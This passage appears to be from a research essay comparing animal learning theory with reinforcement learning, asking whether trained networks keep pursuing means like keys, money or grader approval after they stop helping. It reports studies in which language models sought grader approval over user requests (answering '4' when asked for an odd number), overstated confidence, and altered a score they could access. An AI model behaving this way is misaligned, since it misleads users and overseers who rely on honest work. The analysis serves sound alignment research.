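The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but no experiment has yet shown which differences matter.

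These results suggest that training could produce a model that seeks approval, an outcome that competes with intrinsification. Information helps in many training tasks and money in some, but approval helps in all of them, because training rewards the grader's score. If variety in the tasks favours whatever works most widely, it should favour seeking approval over seeking any particular means. A model that wanted only approval would collect keys only when this pleased the grader, so it would not fit the third premise.

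A network could still acquire both. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler rules in ordinary conversation. A model may also seek approval as a means to something else, such as keeping its goals from being changed. Their measure does not distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

### When the means stops helping

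The small agents that gathered surplus keys and shields are the clearest evidence that networks can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, though mostly when they have rarely or never encountered a case where it was useless. The language models that drifted in the simulated investment fund are weaker evidence, because they were not rewarded for profit in training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a possible mechanism. It compares a model that seeks high scores for their own sake with one that seeks them only to serve a long-term goal. The second model needs an extra reasoning step, such as "stop if this no longer serves my goal". If high scores serve the goal throughout training, that step never changes what the model does, and it might atrophy. By the same reasoning, an agent might at first fetch keys only when there is a chest to open, then stop checking for a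 chest if there always is one.

This would give networks a version of the mechanism that Allport never found for people, in which a means becomes independent of its purpose because the link between them goes unused. The idea is still a conjecture. Training does not automatically erase a computation that has no effect on reward, although some methods also shrink weights in general, which could gradually weaken it. Language models also need to check whether a step is necessary in many other tasks, so they are less likely to lose this ability than an agent trained only on mazes.

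Learned shortcuts can outlast the training that produced them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models learned to copy text to score better on automatic measures, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to alter a score they had access to. Some of these shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove. The models' normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that would have missed the problem. But a shortcut that still earns a high score is still useful to the model, so its persistence is only indirect evidence about whether models keep using means that have stopped being useful.

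### A motive or a habit

The fourth premise has almost no evidence for ordinary means, because the experiments with keys and shields did not give the agents a new way to get keys or shields.

The experiments on approval come closer. Højmark's models first went through reinforcement learning and only later read what the grader supposedly liked. They then changed their behaviour to match, whether the grader favoured breaking a promise or a particular way of writing loops in a program. When two copies of a model read opposite information, their behaviour moved in opposite directions, which a habit formed during reinforcement learning could not have done, so in this respect the behaviour was goal-directed.

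In an example from a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the request showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered "4".

Unlike a rat in a new-response test, the models could already do everything the grader was supposed to like. The researchers also didn't devalue the approval, which they could have done by teaching another copy that no grader would score or change it again. If that copy still sided with the grader, that would suggest either that it wanted approval for its own sake or that siding with graders had become a habit. If it stopped, approval had probably been a means to something else.

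### How far the comparison with animals holds

Because fixed weights rule out extinction, a drive formed in training could be more stable than any drive a rat acquires. But fixed weights also prevent new drives from forming while the network is in use. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their account of changing goals requires agents that keep adapting, and they expect developers to build such agents because they will be more useful. Continued training could also weaken a useless pursuit, provided that the pursuit reduces the agent's reward.

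Losing the critic also limits the comparison, because it leaves a deployed network with no direct counterpart to the stored value that may have led Parkinson's rats to learn a new way of getting a cue. If the network still pursues a means, its policy must be producing that behavior, and would have to find any new route by planning or by using what it observes or stores during deployment.

Networks also lack bodily needs, which weakens one reason to expect acquired drives in them but removes one limit on such drives. Hull's followers explained acquired drives by the relief that came when fear or another unpleasant state subsided. There is no good evidence of a similar state in networks, so it would be a mistake to expect a network to crave money because it has learned to fear being without it. But hunger and fullness regularly interrupt an animal's pursuits. A network that pursued money would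 not stop because it had enough, unless its training or instructions had given it some idea of how much was enough.

Language models can also reason about whether a means is still useful. This makes them more like the salt-deprived rats, which changed their behaviour at once, than like a simple learner that has to fail repeatedly first. Most recent models in the simulated investment fund recognized that their goal had changed and acted on it. But a model can also easily find reasons to keep collecting information or money, since more of either might always turn out to help.

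The training text of language models creates a further difficulty, because human writing is full of misers and ambitious politicians. A model that sought money or power might be imitating such characters. Its behaviour would then be no evidence for intrinsification, even if it was just as dangerous. The "told copy" that Schulz and Scheuber propose would help to distinguish imitation from intrinsification.

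### Four predictions

Learning theory is more useful if it predicts which kinds of training will make a pursuit last, but not all of its predictions carry over directly to neural networks. Zimmerman's rats kept pressing for a buzzer much longer if water had followed the buzzer only occasionally. A network trained with the simplest policy-gradient rule could instead stop sooner after such intermittent reward.

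Suppose the network repeatedly chooses whether to fetch a key. Let π be the probability that it does. Measured on the scale of log-odds, its preference for fetching changes on average by

α · π(1 − π) · (reward for fetching − reward for skipping)

where α is the step size. If keys have always been useful, training might have pushed π to 0.999. If they were useful only sometimes, it might have stopped at 0.99. When keys then become useless and fetching one costs a little reward, π(1 − π) is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The network that found keys consistently useful unlearns about ten times more slowly at first, because it so rarely tries skipping. Longer training should have the same effect, since it also pushes π towards 1.

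A network that can remember its earlier attempts may behave more like the rats. If a door opened on only one try in ten during training, the network would benefit from learning to keep trying after several failures, and it might continue even after the door stopped opening.

What a network learns to pursue also depends on whether it can tell when a means will help. Suppose fetching a key reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the key adds 10 in one maze out of five. An agent that cannot tell the mazes apart gains an average of 10/5 − 1 = 1 per maze by always fetching the key. An agent that can tell them apart gains an average of (10 − 1)/5 = 1.8 by fetching it only where it works. A network should therefore learn to keep fetching the key where it is useless if it cannot tell the mazes apart, but not if it can.

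Adding training cases where the means is useless has worked for keys in small mazes, but it is less likely to work for approval. Every training case has some kind of score, so approval is always useful in training, and a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants loses nothing by seeking approval.

| Change in training | Source in learning theory | Expected in networks | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
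| The means leads to more kinds of outcome | Skinner's generalized reinforcers; pigeons kept earning tokens with two uses as their needs changed | The network seeks the means in more new situations, if it treats its different forms as one thing. Approval may win out instead. | Not for ordinary means. *Physics of RL* supports the prediction for reward-seeking in a toy model. |
| The means is useful only some of the time | Zimmerman's rats and the buzzer | More persistence if the network remembers its attempts and cannot see when the means will help. Less if it can see, or if it follows the simple rule above. | No |
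| Some training cases make the means useless | Extinction, and learning to tell signals apart | The pursuit weakens once such cases are common enough, or if training seeks them out. Little effect on approval-seeking. | Yes for keys in small mazes, where ordinary training needed about 10% of such cases. Not for approval. |
| Training lasts longer | Adams's rats, which stopped responding to devaluation after 500 rewarded presses | A pursuit that was always useful becomes harder to unlearn. This could be habit and need not mean a stronger motive. | Not for ordinary means. Højmark and colleagues found more approval-seeking later in o3's training; vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. |
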